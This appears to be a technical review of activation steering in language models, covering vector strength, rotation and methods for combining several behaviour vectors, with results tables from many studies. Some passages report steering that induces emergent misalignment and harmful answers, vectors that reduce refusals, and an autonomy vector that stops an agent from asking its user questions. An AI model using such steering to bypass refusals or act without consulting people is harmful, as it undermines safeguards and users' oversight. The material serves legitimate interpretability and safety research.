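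Fixed and token-dependent strengths restored the traits about equally well in Llama 3.3 70B, but the fixed strength harmed general ability more. In conversations of five to ten turns, the fixed strength caused the most repetition and the reflection method caused the least. Reducing repetition may matter more for a setting that stays on throughout a conversation than for a single reply.

The reflection method makes the largest changes to tokens furthest from the target behaviour. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes nearly the opposite rule, which allows larger changes to tokens that already express the target feature and smaller ones to unrelated tokens. It is unknown which rule is better for intermediate settings.

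### Adding a vector or rotating the activation

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length, but the angle it turns is not in proportion to the added vector's length. If an activation has a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns it by 27° and increases its length to 11.2. Adding one of length 10 turns it by 45° and increases its length to 14.1. Half the added length therefore produces about 59% of the turn, even before later layers process the result.

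Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue for rotating activations instead. Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, which makes an added vector hard to scale. The rescaling of vectors before each layer's calculations also makes direction matter more than length. A rotation sets the angle directly and keeps the length:

new activation = original length × [γ × behaviour direction + √(1 − γ²) × perpendicular direction]

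Both directions have length 1, and the perpendicular one is the part of the original direction that is unrelated to the behaviour. The number γ is the cosine between the new activation and the behaviour direction. At γ = 0 the two are perpendicular, and at γ = 1 they point the same way, so everything else the activation represented is lost.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this reasoning on seven models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. Classifiers given only an activation's direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

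Keeping the length fixed was still not always best. At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting tested, increasing the length by 20% after the rotation reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length leaves too little room for the other information the model needs. Adding just enough of the vector to reach the same angle also increases the length, and at high strengths it kept the text more fluent than strict rotation did. At low and moderate strengths, it changes the length only slightly, so the choice between adding and rotating probably matters less there than choosing the angle separately for each token.

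## How behaviour changes as the vector is strengthened

Halving a steering vector's strength does not always halve the change in behaviour. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, described their coefficient as allowing "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior". In later studies that measured behaviour at several strengths, some response curves rise fairly steadily, while others level off, collapse or change direction.

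### Personality scores at four strengths

The results that best support gradual control come from personality questionnaires. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the Big Five traits. They steered a single layer at strengths from −1 to 2 and gave the model scenarios based on a standard questionnaire. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the replies on a five-point scale. For most traits, the correlation between strength and score was above 0.9. The exception was the "dependable" vector, whose scores levelled off, probably because training had already made the model conscientious.

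The judge also scored each trait from 0 to 100 in replies to ordinary questions. The last column of the table shows the share of the change between strengths 0 and 2 that had happened by strength 1.

| Vector | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Share reached at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | – | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 87% |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 81% |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 77% |
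| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 76% |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 64% |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 50% |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 39% |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 37% |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | no real change |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 | no real change |

Only "solitary" fits the 50% share expected if half the strength gave half the effect. The careless vector had most of its effect before strength 1, so a moderately careless reply would need a strength between 0 and 1, where the table has no measurements. The nervous vector had most of its effect after strength 1.

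Scores can correlate highly with strength even when they change unevenly. The correlation is 0.95 for the four "nervous" scores and 0.92 for the three "careless" scores, although the two curves bend in opposite directions.

The model scored above 90 for "calm", "dependable" and "compassionate" without any steering, so adding the vectors for these traits could hardly raise the scores. To get a middling score, the user has to subtract the vector. At a strength of −1, calmness fell from 96.1 to 54.8. The score for "self-interested" stayed low when its vector was added, reaching only 20.8 at a strength of 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training.

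These scores are averages, so they don't show whether the behaviour was graded or mixed. Feng and colleagues also built a system in which the model chooses its own strengths during a conversation, but the system ignores strengths of 0.5 or less, so it doesn't test the weakest settings either.

### An agent at increasing strengths

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) counted a model's actions instead of rating its tone. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each token. It worked through 50 scenarios as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap ran each scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

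Yap trained a probe for each of five traits and converted the probe's weights into a steering vector. A probe is a simple model, which here predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the trait. The table shows the average number of actions per scenario for three of the vectors when Yap added them at every token.

| Vector | Strength | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Runs with no tool call |
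|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Deference | 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference | 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

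Yap describes the autonomy curve as a smooth rise followed by a collapse. That fits the "other tool calls", although strength 1 produced only about a third of the increase seen at strength 2. It doesn't fit the number of questions to the user, which rose slightly at strength 1 compared with no steering, then fell almost to zero at strength 2. The rise is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that strength 1 reduced questions. Individual runs also varied widely, with an average of 2.10 other tool calls at strength 2 and a standard deviation of 2.14.

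The deference vector had a narrower useful range, with a clear effect at strength 2 and total collapse at 3. Steering towards deference also made the model ask the user questions less often, which is the opposite of the intended effect by Yap's measure, because it counts a run as deferential if the model asks the user anything. This may be because the training prompts defined deference partly as following instructions literally and not challenging them, which doesn't require asking questions.

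Tool use followed a second pattern, in which the model did worse at intermediate strengths than at either end. The share of runs with no tool call rose from 38% to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3. At strength 3, 88% of all calls were web searches. Yap describes this as passing through unstable formatting into a new mode of behaviour.

Among runs with at least one tool call, however, the average number of calls rose from 2.2 without steering to 3.1 at strength 1, 4.3 at strength 2 and 5.8 at strength 3. Compared with no steering, more runs at strength 2 made no calls, while the others made about twice as many. This is mixed behaviour, and the overall average of 1.8 calls per run describes neither group well.

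In a third pattern, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors stopped the model from asking questions but did not get it to do anything else. Even in the best condition for risk calibration, 70% of runs contained no tool call. At strength 2, the persistence vector reduced the number of turns, which was Yap's measure of persistence.

These two vectors nevertheless had the largest effects on the autonomy measure, because it counts every run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the model does nothing. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly affect the same disposition, whether to act or to ask, but acknowledges that part of this overlap comes from how the measures were defined.

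The accuracy of the probes did not predict which pattern a vector would follow. Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in the labels that a probe accounts for:

| Trait | Probe R² | Response to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | Rise, then collapse |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | Suppression |
| Tool use | 0.792 | Worse in the middle, then a new mode |
| Deference | 0.737 | Rise, then collapse |
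| Persistence | 0.561 | Suppression |

The vectors for risk calibration and tool use came from the same layer and had similar lengths, but they were almost perpendicular, and only the tool-use vector led to new actions. The direction a probe finds correlates with a behaviour but may not cause it.

The exact shape of each curve is uncertain because the data cover one model, 50 scenarios per setting and only three to five strengths per vector. The curve also depends on which tokens are steered. When Yap steered only the prompt with the autonomy vector at strength 3, the model made no tool call in 72% of runs, twice the share when steering every token. Steering only the generated tokens had no detectable effect at strengths 1 and 2.

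### How coherence limits the range

An agent that produces garbled text can't call a tool, so the share of runs with no tool call is a rough measure of incoherence. For the autonomy vector, this share was still slightly lower at strength 3 than without steering, so it showed little sign of the collapse at strength 5.

In other experiments, quality declined from the start. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) extracted vectors for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B and tested strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout that range, approaching zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average includes the highest strengths, it overstates the loss of coherence at a well-chosen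 strength.

If the trait score rises and then falls as the vector is strengthened, each middling score occurs at two strengths. A score of 50 could mean a mild trait in fluent text at the lower strength, or fragments of a strong trait in incoherent text at the higher one. A binary search over the whole range could settle on the higher strength, so a search for a target score should start from zero and measure coherence at every step.

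The way researchers count a behaviour can also create such a peak. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that captured how training on insecure code had changed its activations. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. The misalignment rate rose at low strengths and fell at high ones as the text degenerated, so the fall doesn't mean the model had become safer. Although the vector was derived from coding tasks, its side effects included harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested.

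*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored replies from 0 to 4 on expressing the target concept, following the instruction and fluency. It combined the three scores using the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strengthening the vector tended to raise the concept score but eventually lowered the other two, so the combined score peaked at moderate strengths. This peak is the best compromise between expressing the concept and preserving the quality of the text, not the point at which the concept is moderately expressed.

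A vector's length relative to the activations it modifies is a poor predictor of when text will become incoherent. Turner and colleagues found that their anger vector at a strength of 10 was nearly ten times as long as the activations it modified. They estimate that it made up about 90% of the resulting activations, yet GPT-2 XL still wrote readable, angry text. A random vector of the same length also left the text about as coherent as usual. But at a strength of 100, a wedding vector produced broken sentences that kept returning to weddings.

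The direction of the vector matters too. At a strength of 3, Yap's tool-use vector was larger relative to the activations than the deference vector (12.8 versus 10.2), but only the deference vector made the model collapse. The two vectors acted at different layers, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a strength that is safe for one vector may not be safe for another.

### Which behaviours respond to a vector

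Some behaviours have no useful intermediate setting because the vector can't produce them at any strength. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting the same model, using average trait scores out of 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
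| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They think this is because a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because character types did better than personality traits in their separate test of different strengths, though public figures did worst in both analyses. They steered only layer 15, and other layers might suit other behaviours better.

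They also tested whether a clearer contrast between the positive and negative examples makes a better vector. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this contrast and the resulting trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. As with Yap's probes, a measurement taken before steering did not predict how well steering would work. In the case they plotted, a vegan persona, using more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

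Xu and colleagues varied how specific the target was. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choices, and the most specific one to use the word "self-authored". The table shows Gemma 2 9B's combined scores on personality, averaged over eight targets at each level of specificity. The researchers chose the best strength for each vector on separate validation examples.

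| Target | Prompt | Difference-of-means vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad aim | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Manner of expression | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Exact wording | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

The vectors matched or beat a written instruction for broad aims, but the standard vector failed almost completely for exact wording. The trained vector did better, though it scored only 0.71 and 0.86 on the other two models. Increasing the strength did not help, because the concept score often stayed low even when the text had clearly deteriorated. Vectors therefore seem better suited to traits such as warmth or independence than to rules about particular words.

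### From assistant to mystic

Strengthening the vector can also replace one behaviour with another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles that a model fully adopted.

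"The Assistant Axis" tested steering by giving models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger, and asking them questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually helped with the role while still identifying as an AI. Steering them moderately away from the assistant made them more likely to adopt the role completely, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical language.

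When told that it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen without steering identified itself as Qwen, a language model. With steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it identified itself as "C-17", a coder who prays to the god of the code.

The intermediate character is not a weaker version of the final one. Alex Carter is an ordinary person, with no trace of mysticism. The characters also differed between models:

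- Llama was the most likely to adopt another identity, and its new identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman ones.
- Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, such as an invented software system.
- Qwen most often claimed to be human, with a birthplace or years of work experience.

At the highest strengths, Llama and Gemma became mystical, while Qwen often continued to present itself as a human. Readers therefore can't predict what a model will say from a label such as "half assistant", and a setting tested on one model may produce a different character on another.

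Two characters can also be about equally far along the axis and behave differently. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were at similar distances from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers, from 0.39 to 0.52.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, suggest that sudden changes of character may occur because some characters occupy stable regions of activation space, with boundaries between them. A small push within a region changes only something like the character's mood, but once the push crosses a boundary, the model adopts another character. If this is right, steadily strengthening the vector could have little effect for a while and then a large one.

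A related experiment used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After the stored activations of its earlier replies were shifted by about 15% along the assistant axis, it called itself a language model every time. On 12 other questions, the shift lowered a judge's average score for the conscious character from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

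The answer to the identity question seems to change abruptly, but the other answers may have changed gradually. Beckmann and Butlin describe the results as preliminary and the evidence for stable regions as partial. Testing for a boundary would require many small shifts, but this experiment used only one shift.

### Why the same strength gives different results

An early example of mixed behaviour comes from GPT-2 XL. Turner and colleagues usually took their anger vector from layer 20, but in one test they took it from just before layer 2 and added it at layer 20. Activations are much smaller in the early layers, so this vector was weaker. Some samples insulted the reader, while others called the reader "a very nice person". The test didn't isolate the effect of reduced strength, because a vector from another layer may also point in a different direction. The researchers also didn't report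 how many samples were of each kind.

A vector's effect varies between inputs as well as between samples. Suppose that a vector raises a trait score by 30 points on eight prompts and lowers it by 20 on two others. The average is a 20-point rise, even though no prompt rose by that amount and two fell. Bas and Novak report that Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering worked well for some concepts and not at all for others, even when they tried every layer and many strengths. For some "anti-steerable" concepts, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Tan and colleagues also found that irrelevant biases contributed substantially to how well steering worked on individual inputs.

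The starting point also changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and tracked the models' positions on the assistant axis. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position.

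A strength that produces good intermediate behaviour on coding questions could push the model much too far in an emotional conversation.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis instead of fixing the size of the push. With a minimum of 5, the program would move an activation at 2 up to 5 and leave one at 7 unchanged. Capping with a minimum near the assistant's usual position reduced harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. Adding a maximum could in principle hold a model in an intermediate range, but the experiments used only a minimum because they aimed to keep the model in its normal character.

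### Choosing among several steered replies

Another way to deal with unpredictable responses is to generate several replies and keep the one closest to the target. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a ship in a storm. An artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the book from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The researchers calculated a vector from the difference between calm and stormy paragraphs, and trained a probe to estimate the rating from the activations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then wrote a continuous story meant to follow the same sequence of ratings.

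They selected eight combinations of layer and strength whose test passages were spread as evenly as possible along the scale. For each target, one method used the combination that had come closest in these tests. The adaptive method generated a passage with each combination and kept the passage whose probe score was closest to the target. For comparison, a third method stated the target rating in the prompt. The error in the table is on a scale from 0 to 1.

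| Method | Rank correlation with target | Average error | Degenerate passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating stated in the prompt | 0.36 | 0.25 | 44% |
| One preselected steering setting | 0.80 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Best of eight steered passages | 0.96 | 0.046 | 58% |

The preselected settings followed the broad rise and fall of the storm but missed the finer changes. The probe's scores favour the adaptive method because the same probe chose its passages. The artist also rated a shuffled sample without seeing the targets' place in the story. Those ratings had a correlation with the target of 0.88 for the adaptive method and 0.29 for prompting.

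The scores of individual passages suggest that the model did more than switch between calm and storm, although switching alone could also produce a correlation of 0.88. During one climb, the targets were equivalent to 0.25, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 1, and the chosen passages scored 0.25, 0.52, 0.67, 0.76 and 1.00. Single passages were intermediate, at least as measured by the probe, which is better evidence of graded behaviour than an average over many replies.

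The text was often poor. Even without steering, a judge model classed 50% of passages as degenerate. This happened because the model writing them was small and continually worked from its own output. Common faults were wandering from the story and repeating words. Adding a second probe to reject such passages cut their number by a factor of two to three in runs where the model could see its last 100 passages. It also made the story follow the targets less closely, reducing the correlation from 0.96 to 0.79, partly because the first probe sometimes scored a passage as calm when it had only drifted away from the ship.

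## Adding several behaviour vectors at once

A user may want replies that are fairly warm and only slightly humorous, which takes two settings at once. Prompts that set two concepts tend to lose some control over each, and steering vectors can interfere with one another too. The simplest way to combine vectors is a weighted sum:

new activation = old activation + α₁ × vector 1 + α₂ × vector 2 + …

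Each strength α is meant to control one behaviour independently. This assumes that changing one α doesn't affect the other behaviours, either in the layer where the program adds the vectors or in any later layer.

### How two vectors interfere

Suppose the warmth and humour vectors each have length 1, the cosine between them is 0.6, and a trait's level is how far the activation extends along its vector. Adding the warmth vector at strength 1 raises warmth by 1 and humour by 0.6, and adding the humour vector at the same strength raises humour by 1 and warmth by 0.6. Adding both raises each trait by 1.6 instead of 1. Adding the warmth vector and subtracting the humour vector raises warmth by only 0.4 and lowers humour by only 0.4.

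In general:

change in warmth = α₁ + 0.6 × α₂

change in humour = α₂ + 0.6 × α₁

Given the cosine, these equations can be solved for the strengths. Raising both traits by 1 takes a strength of 0.625 on each vector. Raising warmth by 1 without changing humour takes 1.56 on warmth and −0.94 on humour, a combined push of length 1.25. At a cosine of 0.87, the same change in warmth alone takes a push of length 2. Separating similar traits therefore requires larger changes to the activation, which risks making the output less coherent.

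Overlaps of this size do occur. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between vectors for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 14, the cosine was 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic" and −0.45 between "concise" and "expert". Adding both vectors in a pair, each with length 1, would raise each trait by 1.46 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second.

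The lengths of the vectors also matter. If one vector has length 10 and the other 27, adding both at the same strength pushes the second trait 2.7 times as far. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of five personality vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. The longest vector also differed between layers, so using the same strengths at another layer can change which trait dominates.

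Normalising rescales every vector to the same length, which makes the pushes equal, though not necessarily their effects on behaviour, and leaves the overlap.

Orthogonalising removes the overlap, usually by subtracting from the second vector whatever it shares with the first:

new vector 2 = vector 2 − 0.6 × vector 1

The new humour vector has length 0.8 and no longer affects warmth, but the unchanged warmth vector still affects humour. Adding both at a strength of 1 raises warmth by 1 and humour by 1.24. These figures swap if the program alters the warmth vector instead, so the result depends on which vector has the overlap removed.

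### Combining a language with conciseness

Early attempts to add vectors gave conflicting results. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) had little success with sums of safety-related vectors, but Stolfo and colleagues (2025) combined two instructions by adding their vectors at different layers. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that the failures came from poor choices of layer and strength.

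They tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. To get a vector for each of nine languages, they subtracted the average activation for English sentences from the average for sentences in that language. The conciseness vector came from 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". They normalised the vectors and tried each one alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vectors worked best at an early layer and the conciseness vector at a middle one, so in Llama 3.1 8B they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6.

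The combined score was the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of replies in the right language, the reduction in length compared with unsteered replies, and a judge model's rating of relevance and coherence. The average score with the two vectors was generally lower than with a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages. Qwen2.5 14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst.

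One of the published successes shows a weakness in the score. Asked how vaccines work and what herd immunity is, Llama 3.1 8B answered in one line of ungrammatical German that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain. The reply has both traits but leaves out herd immunity. The conciseness measure keeps rising as replies get shorter, so an extremely short reply scores higher than one of moderate length.

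Kang and colleagues had more success combining a language vector with one that makes refusals less likely, which beat prompting on average in all four models. This was an easier comparison, though, because the models often refused even when a prompt told them not to.

Kang and colleagues suggest that sums work when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The language and refusal vectors had cosines close to zero at every depth. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in the later layers, especially for languages that the models split into more tokens. They call this evidence preliminary. One difficulty is that the overlap appeared in later layers than those where they added the vectors. The scoring may also have contributed, because it measured length in tokens, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

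### Combining writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested 36 preferences, such as a formal tone, emojis or rhyme. They used two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, they chose between layers 16 and 20 and looked for the strength that expressed the trait most while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or above. They then applied two vectors at once in five ways:

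- They orthogonalised the second vector against the first and added both.
- They added each vector at its own layer.
- They averaged the two vectors after multiplying each by its own strength.
- They normalised the vectors, averaged them, and added a multiple of the average at layer 16.
- They did the same at layer 20.

The table shows how far the average trait score, out of 100, fell compared with using each vector alone.

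| Method | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of normalised vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of normalised vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

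Even the smallest fall, 15.7 points, is about 22% of the score the same traits reached alone. One trait also tended to dominate. With the last method, the first trait averaged 63.0 in Qwen and the second averaged 49.7.

The choice of strengths may explain much of this. Each vector alone was already as strong as the coherence limit allowed, and the first two methods add both at full strength. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as either one, so the collapse in coherence is unsurprising.

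Averaging two vectors has the opposite problem, because it halves each one. For the normalised vectors, Subbiah and colleagues set the multiple to twice the average length of the original vectors. Each vector is then added at a strength of roughly 1 with two traits, the lowest setting in their initial search from 1 to 5, and about 0.5 with four. This would weaken the traits even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other, and it fits the finding that coherence rose as they added more normalised vectors.

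They also combined up to four vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. A judge rated how well each text followed the preferences, from −2 to 2. Scores fell with every method as the number of vectors grew, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below. The change of task partly explains the low scores, because many vectors tuned on short questions had less effect on summaries and emails even when used alone.

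### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Kang and colleagues mostly compare a sum of vectors with a prompt, whereas Subbiah and colleagues compare it with each vector used alone. A sum could do better than a weak prompt and still express each trait much less than that trait's vector does alone. For language and conciseness, the pair whose prompt was not unusually weak, the sum usually did worse than prompting.

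| | Kang and colleagues | Subbiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Language, conciseness, refusal | 36 writing preferences |
| Separation between layers (8B Llama) | 8 layers for language and conciseness | At most 4 layers |
| Choice of strength | Best balance of trait and relevance | Strongest trait with coherence of at least 75 |
| Comparison | A written instruction | Each vector alone |

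The traits also differ in kind. A model can write almost any content in German, so choosing the language leaves most other choices open, while two writing preferences are more likely to conflict in the same sentence. The choice of layers may matter too, because adding vectors at layers further apart gives the model more computation in between. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Tuning the strengths together is safest, since a strength that works for one vector alone may be too high once a second is added.

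### Adding and subtracting personality traits

Feng and colleagues got more encouraging results by doing arithmetic with their Big Five vectors. They used the same scenario-based questionnaire as in their tests of single vectors and checked three combinations:

- "Outgoing" plus "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness.
- "Outgoing" minus "solitary" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone.
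- "Outgoing" minus "compassionate" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

The second result shows little about combining traits, because "outgoing" and "solitary" are opposite ends of one trait and their vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Subtracting the "solitary" vector from the "outgoing" one is therefore much like using a larger strength for "outgoing". The third result is the most informative, because it comes from moving two different traits in opposite directions.

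The vectors were only roughly perpendicular. "Nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine similarity, which Feng and colleagues attribute to texts that describe anxious people as inattentive. They argue that such side effects are predictable enough that vector arithmetic still works. But these three tests cover only whether average scores rose or fell, not by how much or whether single replies show both traits.

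### Trained gates and classifiers

One way to reduce interference is to apply each vector only to the tokens that need it. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, did this with MAT-Steer, which trains a gate for each trait:

new activation = old activation + gate 1 × vector 1 + gate 2 × vector 2 + …

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a small formula computes from the token's activation. Training adjusts the gates and vectors together so that activations from undesirable text resemble those from desirable text. It also penalises gates that open too often or on text that is already desirable, and vectors that are not perpendicular to each other. After adding the vectors, the program restores the activation's original length.

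One method steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, less toxicity and less bias at once. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests rose from 49.9% to 61.9%, from 48.1% to 57.6%, and from 51.8% to 60.3%. The best earlier steering method on each test scored 58.6%, 54.7% and 58.1%.

The perpendicular vectors seem to have mattered less than the gates. Removing the penalty on overlapping vectors lowered truthfulness accuracy by about 2 points, to 59.7%, while removing the penalty on steering text that is already desirable lowered it by more than 4 points, to 57.4%. The gates were also selective, with the toxicity gate averaging 0.61 on toxic text and 0.08 on neutral text.

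A second approach avoids having one vector per trait. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced K-Steering, which trains a single small neural network to recognise several tones or debating styles from a model's activations. To steer, the program calculates how to change the current activation so that the network's scores for the wanted traits rise:

new activation = old activation − α × gradient of the loss

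The loss is low when the network gives high scores to the wanted traits and low scores to the unwanted ones. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. Because the network is non-linear, this direction depends on the current activation, so the same request can push the activations of two tokens in different directions.

The researchers measured success with another network that read the model's final layer. With two tones, K-Steering raised the average probability of the wanted tones by 0.21 in an OLMo model and 0.17 in a Llama model, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for averaged vectors. In a Mistral model, averaged vectors raised it more, by 0.12 compared with 0.09, although the researchers describe K-Steering as ahead throughout in the paper's text. With three tones, K-Steering's gains shrank to between 0.07 and 0.09, so it didn't prevent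 dilution.

A language model judging the written replies preferred K-Steering in 10 of 15 comparisons, but in only 2 of the 5 that had three targets. The researchers had picked these cases because K-Steering had its largest leads there on the final-layer network's scores, so the disagreement casts doubt on those scores.

### Rotating towards several traits

ORBIT needs no trained gates or classifier. It extends the rotation method for single traits, which turns an activation without changing its length. The program first collects two directions for each trait, the usual contrast vector and the main remaining difference between the paired examples. It builds one set of perpendicular axes that covers the directions of all the traits. At each token, it then takes four steps:

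1. It measures how far the activation extends along each trait's contrast vector.
2. It gives each trait a weight. The weight is zero if the activation already points towards the trait, and otherwise it equals the distance on the wrong side of zero.
3. It adds the trait directions together using these weights, which gives a target direction.
4. It turns the part of the activation that lies within the shared axes to the target direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

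In a simplified case with two perpendicular traits, suppose a token's levels are −3 and −4. The weights are then 3 and 4, and the rotation changes the levels to 3 and 4, so the trait the token lacked most ends up stronger. The program can also add a small extra push after the rotation for traits that are hard to bring out.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of five tones, such as casual and concise, and of five personality traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. The table gives the average score out of 10 when they targeted two tones or traits at once.

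| Targets and model | No steering | Sum of vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Tones, Qwen2.5 7B | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Tones, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Personality, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Personality, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Personality, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

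ORBIT's advantage was large for personality and modest for tones. Coherence stayed between 86 and 90 out of 100. K-Steering and MAT-Steer hardly changed the scores in this re-test. On combinations of three personality traits, MAT-Steer scored 1.78, compared with 1.71 without steering and 3.46 for ORBIT.

With three tones, the sum did about as well as ORBIT, scoring slightly higher in two of the three models. Under ORBIT, only 39% to 48% of the targeted tones improved in a typical reply. The paper reports this measure inconsistently for two personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, giving 57% in the text and 81% in the table.

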